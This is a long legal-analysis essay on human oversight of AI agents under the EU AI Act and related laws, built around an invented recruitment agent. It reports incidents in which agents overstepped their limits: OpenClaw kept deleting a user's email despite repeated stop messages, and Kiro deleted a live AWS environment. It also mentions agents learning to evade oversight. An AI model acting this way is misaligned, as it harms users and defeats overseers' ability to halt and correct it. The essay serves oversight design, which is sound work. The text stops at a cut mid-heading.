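# Human oversight as a legal requirement for AI agents, and whether stop mechanisms can meet it

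## What counts as human oversight of an AI agent

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can follow what the system does and change the outcome when they need to. It includes the arrangements that make this possible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. The idea predates current AI, and aviation and the control of autonomous weapons each developed a version of it. The EU AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and the listed means include a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

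The EU wrote the Act before AI agents came into wide use. Agents are harder to oversee than the systems the Act's drafters knew, mainly because agents take actions.

### From outputs to actions

A conventional AI system takes an input and returns a single output, such as a credit score or a ranked list. A person decides what to do with the output, so overseeing the system largely means checking whether the output is right. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited human involvement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions, which invalidates the assumption that a human user always stands between the system and its effects.

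Most current agents are built around a language model, which can only produce output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people can halt AI systems, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model emits a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. This is a tool call, a request by an agent for another program or service to do something, such as send a message or change a record. The result of the call goes back to the model, which produces the next request, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody halts it. An agent may also start other agents and hand them parts of the task.

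As Perez notes, a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and someone has to close them one by one.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are flexible by design, so developers cannot list every possible sequence of actions and test it before release. Supervision therefore has to happen at runtime, while the agent is operating. It is also most difficult then, because intermediate steps accumulate faster than a person can read them. When several models divide the work of planning, executing and evaluating, information can also get lost before any human sees a result.

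### An invented recruitment agent

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that manages a whole recruitment process, with broad discretion over how to filter candidates and which tools to use to check them. A simpler agent makes a better worked example. The one used here and all its numbers are invented.

The agent ranks applicants for an employer and proposes 1,200 rejections a day. Of these, 24 (2%) are wrong, meaning a careful recruiter would have kept the applicant under consideration. The agent can send 20 messages a minute through the employer's mail account, so a full day's rejections go out in an hour, with a wrong one every two and a half minutes on average. The employer can write again to correct a rejection but cannot unsend it, and by then the applicant may have accepted a job elsewhere.

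Two organisations share responsibility for this agent. The software company that developed and sells it is the provider under the EU AI Act, which defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system under its authority. The Act allows the provider to build an oversight measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to put in place, or do both. A recruiter may therefore have the written procedure for stopping the agent, while only the provider can change the software that contains the stop switch.

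### Five forms of oversight

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that "a human in the loop", the usual promise of oversight, is not a safeguard that is simply present or absent. The human may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity or investigate an incident, and each role comes with different information and a different workload. Judging whether oversight is adequate requires separating five activities: approving an action before it happens, monitoring the agent while it works, stopping it, overriding or reversing a result, and reviewing afterwards. An organisation can have any of these without the others.

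An approval gate is a point at which an action cannot proceed until an authorised person accepts it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. A checkpoint in the specification can trigger the pause, as can the agent when its instructions are unclear, or the program coordinating the work when costs mount or behaviour looks unusual. The pause must come before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as notification rather than control if the agent asks only after committing an irreversible action.

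A person can approve an AI agent's plan without monitoring what the agent then does. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. A developer who relies on the plan in this way does not know whether the agent is following it.

Monitoring means observing the agent at work, but the observer may be unable to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on her email inbox and watched, command by command, as it deleted messages in bulk. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account and a screenshot on his blog. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent three increasingly blunt messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's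 *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine.

She found a crude stop mechanism at the computer. A stop mechanism is the technical means and the procedure by which people halt a running agent. It prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. The Gulf News opinion piece *AI’s kill switch* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, and the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete. If a recruiter halts the recruitment agent after it has been sending rejections for 15 minutes, 300 have already gone out and about six of them are wrong.

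Overriding a result means replacing the system's decision with a human one, and reversing it means undoing what has already taken effect. Neither stops the agent from acting. Suppose the recruitment agent misreads a certain foreign diploma. A recruiter who notices one case can reinstate that applicant, but the agent will still reject the next person with the same diploma. Whether a result can be reversed also depends on the kind of action, so *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favour drafts, dry runs and deletion to a recycle bin wherever the task permits.

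Review comes last and can be thorough even if nobody intervened. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system, though somebody documented every one afterwards. The collection covers deepfakes and biased risk scores as well as agents, and the share is an estimate because language models did the coding, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats later review as insufficient where actions are irreversible. It calls for intervention in real time, with confirmation before high-impact actions and an undo function where technically feasible.

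Other authors categorize oversight differently. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found four forms of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring in real time and reviewing afterwards. It counts stopping an agent as monitoring, and correcting results as reviewing. These categories are a reasonable description of how developers spend their effort, but an assessor who used them as a checklist would have passed Yue's setup, since she was monitoring. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that control physical machines, is closer to what an assessor needs because it treats approval, interruption, takeover and after-the-fact review as separate modes that an operator configures.

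Requiring human approval for every action would make much of this less pressing, but few people working on agents think it feasible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving each action becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer, and proposes human decisions at defined points instead, matched to the action's risk and reversibility. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference that firms could probably not rely on a person to check everything an agent does. Some mixture of the five forms is therefore normal, and describing an agent as "under human oversight" tells readers little unless the description includes which forms are in use.

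### Having a control and using it

A person who is able to intervene may still not do so. Perez illustrates this with a simple stop mechanism, the red button beside an escalator. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, though the stop button was marked and anyone could have pressed it. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. In July, the same escalator trapped another rider, and someone used the stop button within about two minutes.

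The machine had the same button on both days, but between the two incidents the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press it. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign caused the difference in rescue time, but they show that nobody could have predicted how long a rescue would take by inspecting the button.

Even trained people with a formal duty to intervene often fail to do so. Pilots must break off an unstable landing approach and go around for another attempt, but they do so in about 3% of cases, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez.

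Other factors also discourage overseers of AI agents from intervening. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users facing repeated permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they accept. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, has a similar effect. A recruiter reviewing 1,200 proposed rejections has the power to refuse all 24 wrong ones. The existence of a "refuse" button is no evidence of how many she would actually refuse, which is an empirical question. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore concludes that an evaluation should measure detection, the quality and speed of intervention, and recovery, instead of looking for "an approval widget".

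### Stating a control and enforcing it

Yue had asked for an approval gate by telling the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, a step known as compaction. By her account, this removed the instruction, which was the only safeguard against the deletions that followed.

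Her gate was a sentence in the model's input. Perez describes an instruction as only another consideration that the model weighs. The program that executes the model's requests, however, is conventional software, which people can restrict by revoking a credential or closing an account, for example. If the agent had not had permission to delete messages from the mailbox, its requests to delete them would have failed regardless of what happened to the instruction.

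A company's procedures can have the same weakness. In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a customer-facing service went down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, and a change of this kind would normally have needed a second person's approval. But these engineers did not need that approval, and the agent had the same permissions as they did.

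Amazon rejects much of this account. It says that the incident briefly interrupted a single service in one region, that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. In both accounts, the permissions allowed the change. Whether the agent or the engineer was at fault, neither the default setting nor the customary second approval blocked it. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the incident.

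For the recruitment agent, a stated control would be a line in its instructions or the employer's policy requiring a recruiter's approval before any rejection is sent. An enforced control would be a mail server that blocks any rejection without a matching approval on record. Both look the same in a compliance document, and the difference appears only when the agent tries to send a rejection that nobody has approved.

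Both doubts apply to a stop button, since the recruiter may not press it in time and pressing it may not halt the sending. Even if she presses it promptly and it works perfectly, it will not show her which 24 of the day's 1,200 rejections are wrong, or recall the ones applicants have already read. Yet a stop is the only device the Act mentions by name, and the easiest to point to in an audit. Which parts of an oversight duty can a stop satisfy, and what would show that it does?

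## Working out what the EU AI Act requires of an agent

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which mentions a "stop" button, applies only to high-risk AI systems. A company that wants to know whether a stop mechanism is enough must therefore first determine whether its agent is high-risk. It must then work out which duties fall on it and which fall on its supplier or customer.

### Whether the agent is high-risk

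The Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats this as a deliberate choice by the legislature, which regulated AI systems whatever their architecture, and argues that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents meet the definition, but point out that they are not necessarily high-risk.

Under Article 6, an agent can be classified as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the agent is a product, or a safety component of one, in a field such as machinery or medical devices, and product safety law for that field requires an assessment by an outside body. The second applies if the agent's use is covered by Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and migration. Both depend on the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft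 Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that purpose is determined by what the provider wrote in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard regards them as a strong indication of how the Commission will assess systems, and expects national authorities to follow them.

The recruitment agent is easy to classify as high-risk. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* places recruitment agents under that point. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

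The provider might still hope for the exemption in Article 6(3), which releases an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists its four conditions, any one of which can suffice:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed;
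- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system that ranks applicants does not qualify for the exemption, even if it only prepares the recruiter's decision, because the exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants is profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data-protection law for automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work.

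Keeping a human decision-maker does not change the classification either. Angene (2026) explains to employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Requiring a person to approve every rejection is therefore a way to meet the oversight duty and does not remove it.

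McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* places purely logistical tools outside the high-risk category. This would probably include an agent that only books interviews with candidates the recruiters have already chosen. But a provider cannot avoid the category by having one agent rank candidates and another send rejections. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines as covering agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A provider that relies on the exemption must document which condition applies and why the system does no profiling, and must register the system in an EU database, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

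Many agents are not high-risk under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes classifying a customer-service agent as high-risk only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions, and placing a coding agent under transparency and cybersecurity rules instead of Annex III. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email was doing a job for which the Act requires no stop button, and the same is probably true of the agent that deleted a live AWS environment.

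### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

An agent usually involves a third company besides the provider and the deployer, the developer of the underlying language model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes the model, which falls under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, from the agent built on it, which falls under the high-risk chapter. The software company that sells the recruitment agent is therefore the provider that has the Article 14 duties, even if it did not train the model and knows little about how it was trained. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen this information gap between model provider, system provider and deployer.

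An employer that develops its own agent and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. An employer that buys one can also turn into a provider later. Under Article 25(1), this happens in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system. The Act defines this as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, so an employer that switches off a built-in approval gate runs this risk.
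- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

### A general-purpose agent

The last of these situations matters most for agents that get their tasks from users. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that reads files, browses the web and sends email, and a recruiter asks it to shortlist applicants. Nobody designed it for recruitment, so either the seller or the employer could count as the provider of a high-risk system.

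Under the European Commission's draft, whether an assistant counts as high-risk depends on how the seller describes it. If the seller presents the assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's examples or marketing contradict it. A seller whose terms forbid hiring decisions but whose website shows the assistant sorting CVs would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system.

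If a seller clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, an employer that uses the assistant for hiring anyway may have changed the assistant's intended purpose. The employer, rather than the seller, would then be the provider and have all the design duties of Article 14 for software it cannot alter. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to share information and technical access with the new one, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. It is uncertain whether one recruiter's request is enough to change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

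If the final guidelines keep this approach, sellers of general-purpose agents will have to either meet the high-risk requirements or convincingly exclude high-risk uses. Many will presumably exclude them because that is cheaper. The legal risk then falls on employers whose staff ignore the exclusion, and those employers are the least able to add a review screen or a stop mechanism. They would do better to block high-risk uses than to try to comply.

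### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 first requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. A control that no one could use successfully therefore falls short. Nor is it enough to review the system's actions only after the event.

Article 14(2) sets the standard for judging that result. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance and technical documentation among these requirements. For the recruitment agent, the remaining risk includes the 24 applicants a day whom it wrongly proposes to reject. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a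 recruiter approving a long list without opening the files.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agent that sends rejections by itself needs stronger measures than one that drafts them. The provider has to build in or identify these measures before the system goes on the market. Merely telling customers to ensure appropriate human oversight does not identify a measure. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to built-in measures, not to the basic duty in Article 14(1). A provider that cannot build in a safeguard therefore still has to make effective oversight possible by other means.

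Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table below applies them to the recruitment agent.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the recruiter would need | What a stop contributes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Known weak points, such as foreign diplomas, and a view of what the agent is doing | Nothing |
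| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and a screen that does not encourage routine approval | Nothing |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The meaning of a rank and the evidence behind it | Nothing |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to keep one applicant in the process or reinstate another | A quick way to cease using the agent, but no correction of any result |
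| (e) Intervene in the operation or interrupt it | A way to hold back one vacancy while the rest continue, and a way to halt everything | The interruption |

The stop button is thus half of one of the five abilities. It overlaps slightly with (d), since a recruiter who halts the agent has also decided not to use it.

The safer reading of (e) is that the overseer needs to be able both to intervene and to interrupt, wherever both are appropriate, though the "or" could also be read as letting the provider choose which to offer. The sentence describes what the overseer is able to do, and telling someone that she may walk or take the bus normally leaves the choice with her. Point (d) uses the same construction, and it would be odd if a provider could offer a way to disregard a result but no way to reverse it.

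The stop must also allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define "safe state". A workable definition is a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm and leaves no dangerous task half done. Suppose the recruitment agent marks an applicant as rejected in the employer's database and then emails them. If the agent halts between the two steps, the applicant is rejected without being told. A halt that lasts past a vacancy's closing date could harm every applicant still in the queue. The provider has to decide in advance what the agent should finish, undo or hand to a person when it is stopped. According to Perez, the clause leaves open what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

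### Whether proportionality allows reliance on a stop

A deployer could object that this interpretation gives too little weight to the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which let a company choose among the five abilities. On the deployer's reading, if constant review is impractical, a company may let its agent run, keep someone ready to stop it, and check the results later.

Official guidance supports part of this argument. AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency for AI, notes in its guide to Article 14 that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. The draft European standard on oversight, available from the German standards body as *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), has separate headings for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, so its drafters evidently do not expect someone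 to watch every system all the time.

But Article 14(4) governs how the provider must supply the system. It does not let the deployer ignore abilities the provider has made available. A stop also depends on other abilities on the list. Someone must notice a problem, which is ability (a), and understand what the output means, which is (c). If 300 rejections have already gone out, someone must find and reverse the wrong ones, which is (d). Even the deployer's own plan, with a stop in reserve and a review afterwards, relies on more than the ability to stop the system.

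The recruitment agent proposes 49 correct rejections for every wrong one, and the wrong ones look like the others, so they would not set off an alarm. An overseer who stopped the agent whenever an error was likely would never run it, and waiting for an obvious breakdown would let all the ordinary errors through. A stop suits failures that are sudden and visible and that affect many people at once, such as when an agent begins rejecting everyone who applied for a particular job.

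The proportionality argument is stronger where individual errors are minor or easy to correct and the main danger is an agent that runs out of control. Even then, under AESIA's guide, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding its verification and governance must be. Proportionality can reduce how much a provider must do for each ability, and in some systems it might require almost nothing for one of them. It is hard to see how it could excuse a provider from four of them when the system decides who is considered for a job. No court has yet ruled on the question, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle it.

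### The duties linked to Article 14

Several other parts of the Act determine whether overseers have the abilities in Article 14 in practice. Recital 73, part of the explanatory preamble, is not binding by itself but helps in interpreting the article. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, concludes from the recital that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override and that guarantee a response to human intervention. An instruction like Yue's, which the agent could lose, would not qualify as such a constraint. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene.

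The provider must cover its oversight measures in two documents. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use, which the employer reads, to describe the measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. Annex IV requires the technical documentation, which is for the authorities, to include an assessment of the measures needed under Article 14. For the recruitment agent, the instructions should at least explain how to stop it sending messages, what happens to messages in the queue, and which kinds of application the agent tends to misjudge.

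Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that the provider and deployer can trace risky situations and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The deployer has the same duty for the logs it controls. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, so the provider of the recruitment agent must decide what to record. If the log omitted the time of each message, a recruiter who had just halted the agent could not tell which applicants had already received a rejection.

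*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes providers' duties as design and information, and deployers' duties as operational. Article 26 sets out the operational duties. The employer must use the agent according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the support they need. A recruiter who knows the agent well but needs a manager's permission to halt it lacks that authority, and she may also be blamed for errors she had no power to prevent. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. EU data-protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated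 processing.

Article 26(5) contains something close to a duty to stop. The deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend the use. Suppose an employer learns that the agent misreads a certain foreign diploma and rejects most people who hold it. The employer must not let the agent keep processing them while it waits for the provider's next software update. A manager can take an afternoon to suspend use by withdrawing the agent from service, whereas the stop button is for the minutes when the agent is sending messages. An employer needs a procedure for each, and the Article 26 duty depends on monitoring good enough to reveal such risks.

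### Who checks compliance

No outside body has to approve the recruitment agent before it goes on sale. Under Article 43, the provider of an Annex III system in any area except biometrics assesses its own compliance, which the Act calls internal control. The provider checks its quality management, technical documentation and design process against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system. Biometric systems can use internal control only if the provider has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise they need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to carry it out. Systems covered by product safety law go through the product's existing assessment.

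One step earlier, the provider also decides for itself whether its system is high-risk. National market surveillance authorities supervise that decision, and Article 80 lets them re-examine a system whose provider has claimed the exemption. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act, including a rejected applicant, can complain to these authorities.

Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk can evaluate it. If it finds a breach, it can order the provider or deployer to correct the problem, withdraw the system from the market or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system on its national market. The authority can therefore in effect order a stop, though on a timescale of weeks. With agents, it may be unclear which authority should act. Gardhouse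 and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of responsibility between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise that supervision requires.

Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems, including oversight, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €800 million, the limit would be €24 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, so a software company with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. Supplying incorrect or misleading information to an authority carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A provider whose documentation falsely claimed that its system had a working stop mechanism could therefore breach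 both rules.

### Dates, standards and guidance

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. In 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The current text of Article 14 lists the same five abilities as before.

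The recruitment agent therefore falls under Article 14 from 2 December 2027, unless Article 111(2) exempts it. That provision exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, provided their design does not change significantly afterwards. The Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but they appeared before the EU adopted the Omnibus, so a provider hoping to use the exemption should check the date in the consolidated text. An agent may not keep the exemption for long, because providers often replace the underlying model or add tools, and either could be a significant change.

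Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that translates a legal requirement into specifications. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, which is particularly valuable if the provider assesses itself. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

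The standard on human oversight is still unfinished, and its number has changed, which makes older guidance confusing. The Spanish guide and the VDE article refer readers to prEN 18229-1. When that draft went out for comment in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it covered only logging. Human oversight is now in a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN published on 7 August 2026 and opened to comments until 7 October. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act, this kind of enquiry is normally followed by a formal vote, publication by the standards bodies, and an assessment before the EU officially lists the standard. The presumption of compliance applies only after that listing.

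The draft's table of contents indicates what a provider should prepare for. It has headings on the timeframe for reacting to a risk, overload, testing for automation bias, and the limits on residual risk when the provider leaves a measure to the deployer. The section on intervention treats disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition" as four separate functions, which supports the view that the ability to halt an agent does not replace the ability to correct a result. However, the headings do not show how strict each requirement is, and the text may still change.

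The Commission's classification guidelines are at a similar stage. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission published them on 19 May 2026, consulted on them until 23 July, and is due to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It also plans guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements themselves, which would be more useful to someone designing oversight.

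In the meantime, AESIA's guide is one of the few official documents that works through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. The agency developed it with companies in a Spanish pilot programme, and it is not binding. Under the guide, a human should be present at some point in the process, and the design should let people interpret the system's reasoning and results. The guide divides the five abilities into those that concern understanding the system, (a) and (c), and those that concern the overseer's independence from it, (b), (d) and (e). Its practical measures include interfaces, a governance model and "forced error", which is meant to keep overseers alert. It also comes with a self-assessment questionnaire.

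The guide's examples are an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid. In one scenario, a faulty sensor leads the pump's software to propose the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient takes it. A stop button would not help that patient, because the system appears to be working normally. The recruitment agent's wrong rejections would also look like normal operation. The examples are less helpful for an agent that plans its own steps and chooses its own tools. The guide also dates from December 2025, before the Omnibus and the separate draft standard.

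### Whether the Act fits agents

Some scholars doubt that better guidance would be enough. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the Act's oversight rules assume people can understand what an agent is doing and can halt or reverse its actions. An agent may act too fast for people to follow or stop it, and some of its actions, such as completed transactions, may be impossible to undo, which may leave no clear safe state to return to. They also criticise Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as human attention, when control over agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

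*AI Agents Under EU Law* starts from the same text and tries to derive duties that a provider can carry out. It considers the Act's requirements general enough to apply to agents, and recommends that the provider first make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The provider can then work out which laws apply and where oversight is necessary. The paper also recommends enforcing limits on the agent's privileges outside the language model, where the model's output cannot change them. It warns that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results, may teach an agent to evade oversight.

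The criticism about infrastructure seems overstated. Article 12 requires automatic logging, Article 14 allows for oversight measures built into the system, and recital 73 refers to constraints that the system cannot override. The objection about speed is harder to answer, but it applies to some agents more than to others. The recruitment agent sends 20 messages a minute because someone configured it that way. The provider could hold every rejection for a day, which would give a recruiter time to review it and make most mistakes reversible. Since Article 14 requires providers to design systems for oversight, a provider that chose speed can hardly argue that its agent is too fast to oversee. The objection has merit for an agent that blocks cyberattacks, which loses its purpose if it waits. The draft standard has a heading on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so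 its drafters have recognised the problem. Much will depend on what alternatives they allow.

The two sides are also closer on the most difficult agents than the titles of their papers suggest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Gardhouse and Oueslati would regard such a case as evidence of a gap in the framework. But the Act does not guarantee that every agent can be sold for every purpose. The natural reading of Article 14(1) is that a provider may not offer an agent for high-risk uses if nobody can effectively oversee it.

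That reading has an effect only if someone applies it. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the Act leaves providers wide discretion and gives industry a large role in writing the standards, which could weaken the limits on agents. Under internal control, the provider of a recruitment agent decides for itself whether the oversight is effective, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. An authority might not examine that judgment until the agent has rejected many thousands of people.

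## What other laws and regulators require

An employer that recruits in several countries must comply with other laws besides the EU AI Act. Some require a person to take part in decisions that seriously affect people. Others require that a company or an authority be able to stop a system, and American politicians have proposed several more laws of this kind. Financial and technology regulators tend to let firms choose their own controls and hold them responsible for the results. A control that meets one of these requirements may not help meet another.

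### A person in the decision

The best-known rule on human involvement is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a binding law that has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruitment without any human intervention. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

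A company can avoid Article 22 by involving a human in the decision, but European data-protection authorities say in their guidelines that token involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who reviewed the agent's 1,200 proposed rejections in an eight-hour day would have 24 seconds for each. If she accepted them without opening the files, the employer would struggle to show that she had made the decisions.

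The Court of Justice of the European Union made the rule harder to avoid in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates credit scores that lenders use to decide on loans. It argued that the lenders made the decisions and it only prepared them. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would say it had made no decision.

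By the same reasoning, the recruitment agent's ranking could count as the decision if recruiters almost always follow it, even if a recruiter sends every rejection herself. This is an inference from a judgment about credit scores, but the argument does not depend on anything specific to lending. An employer should therefore know how often its recruiters disagree with the agent.

The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. The Act keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It allows companies to automate other significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations,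 obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British employer might therefore let the agent reject applicants by itself and have a person handle the complaints. That arrangement relies on the 24 people wrongly rejected each day to notice the mistake, but few of them would be able to.

California has the most concrete test of human involvement. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement puts a system outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter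 who understands a system's ranking of applicants but sees no other information about them would fail this test.

Colorado also passed a law in 2026, SB 26-189, on automated technology in consequential decisions. Perez found no provision in it for halting a system.

A stop mechanism does little to help an employer comply with any of these rules. Halting the agent every evening, for example, would not add meaningful human involvement in what the agent did during the day.

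### How many laws require a stop

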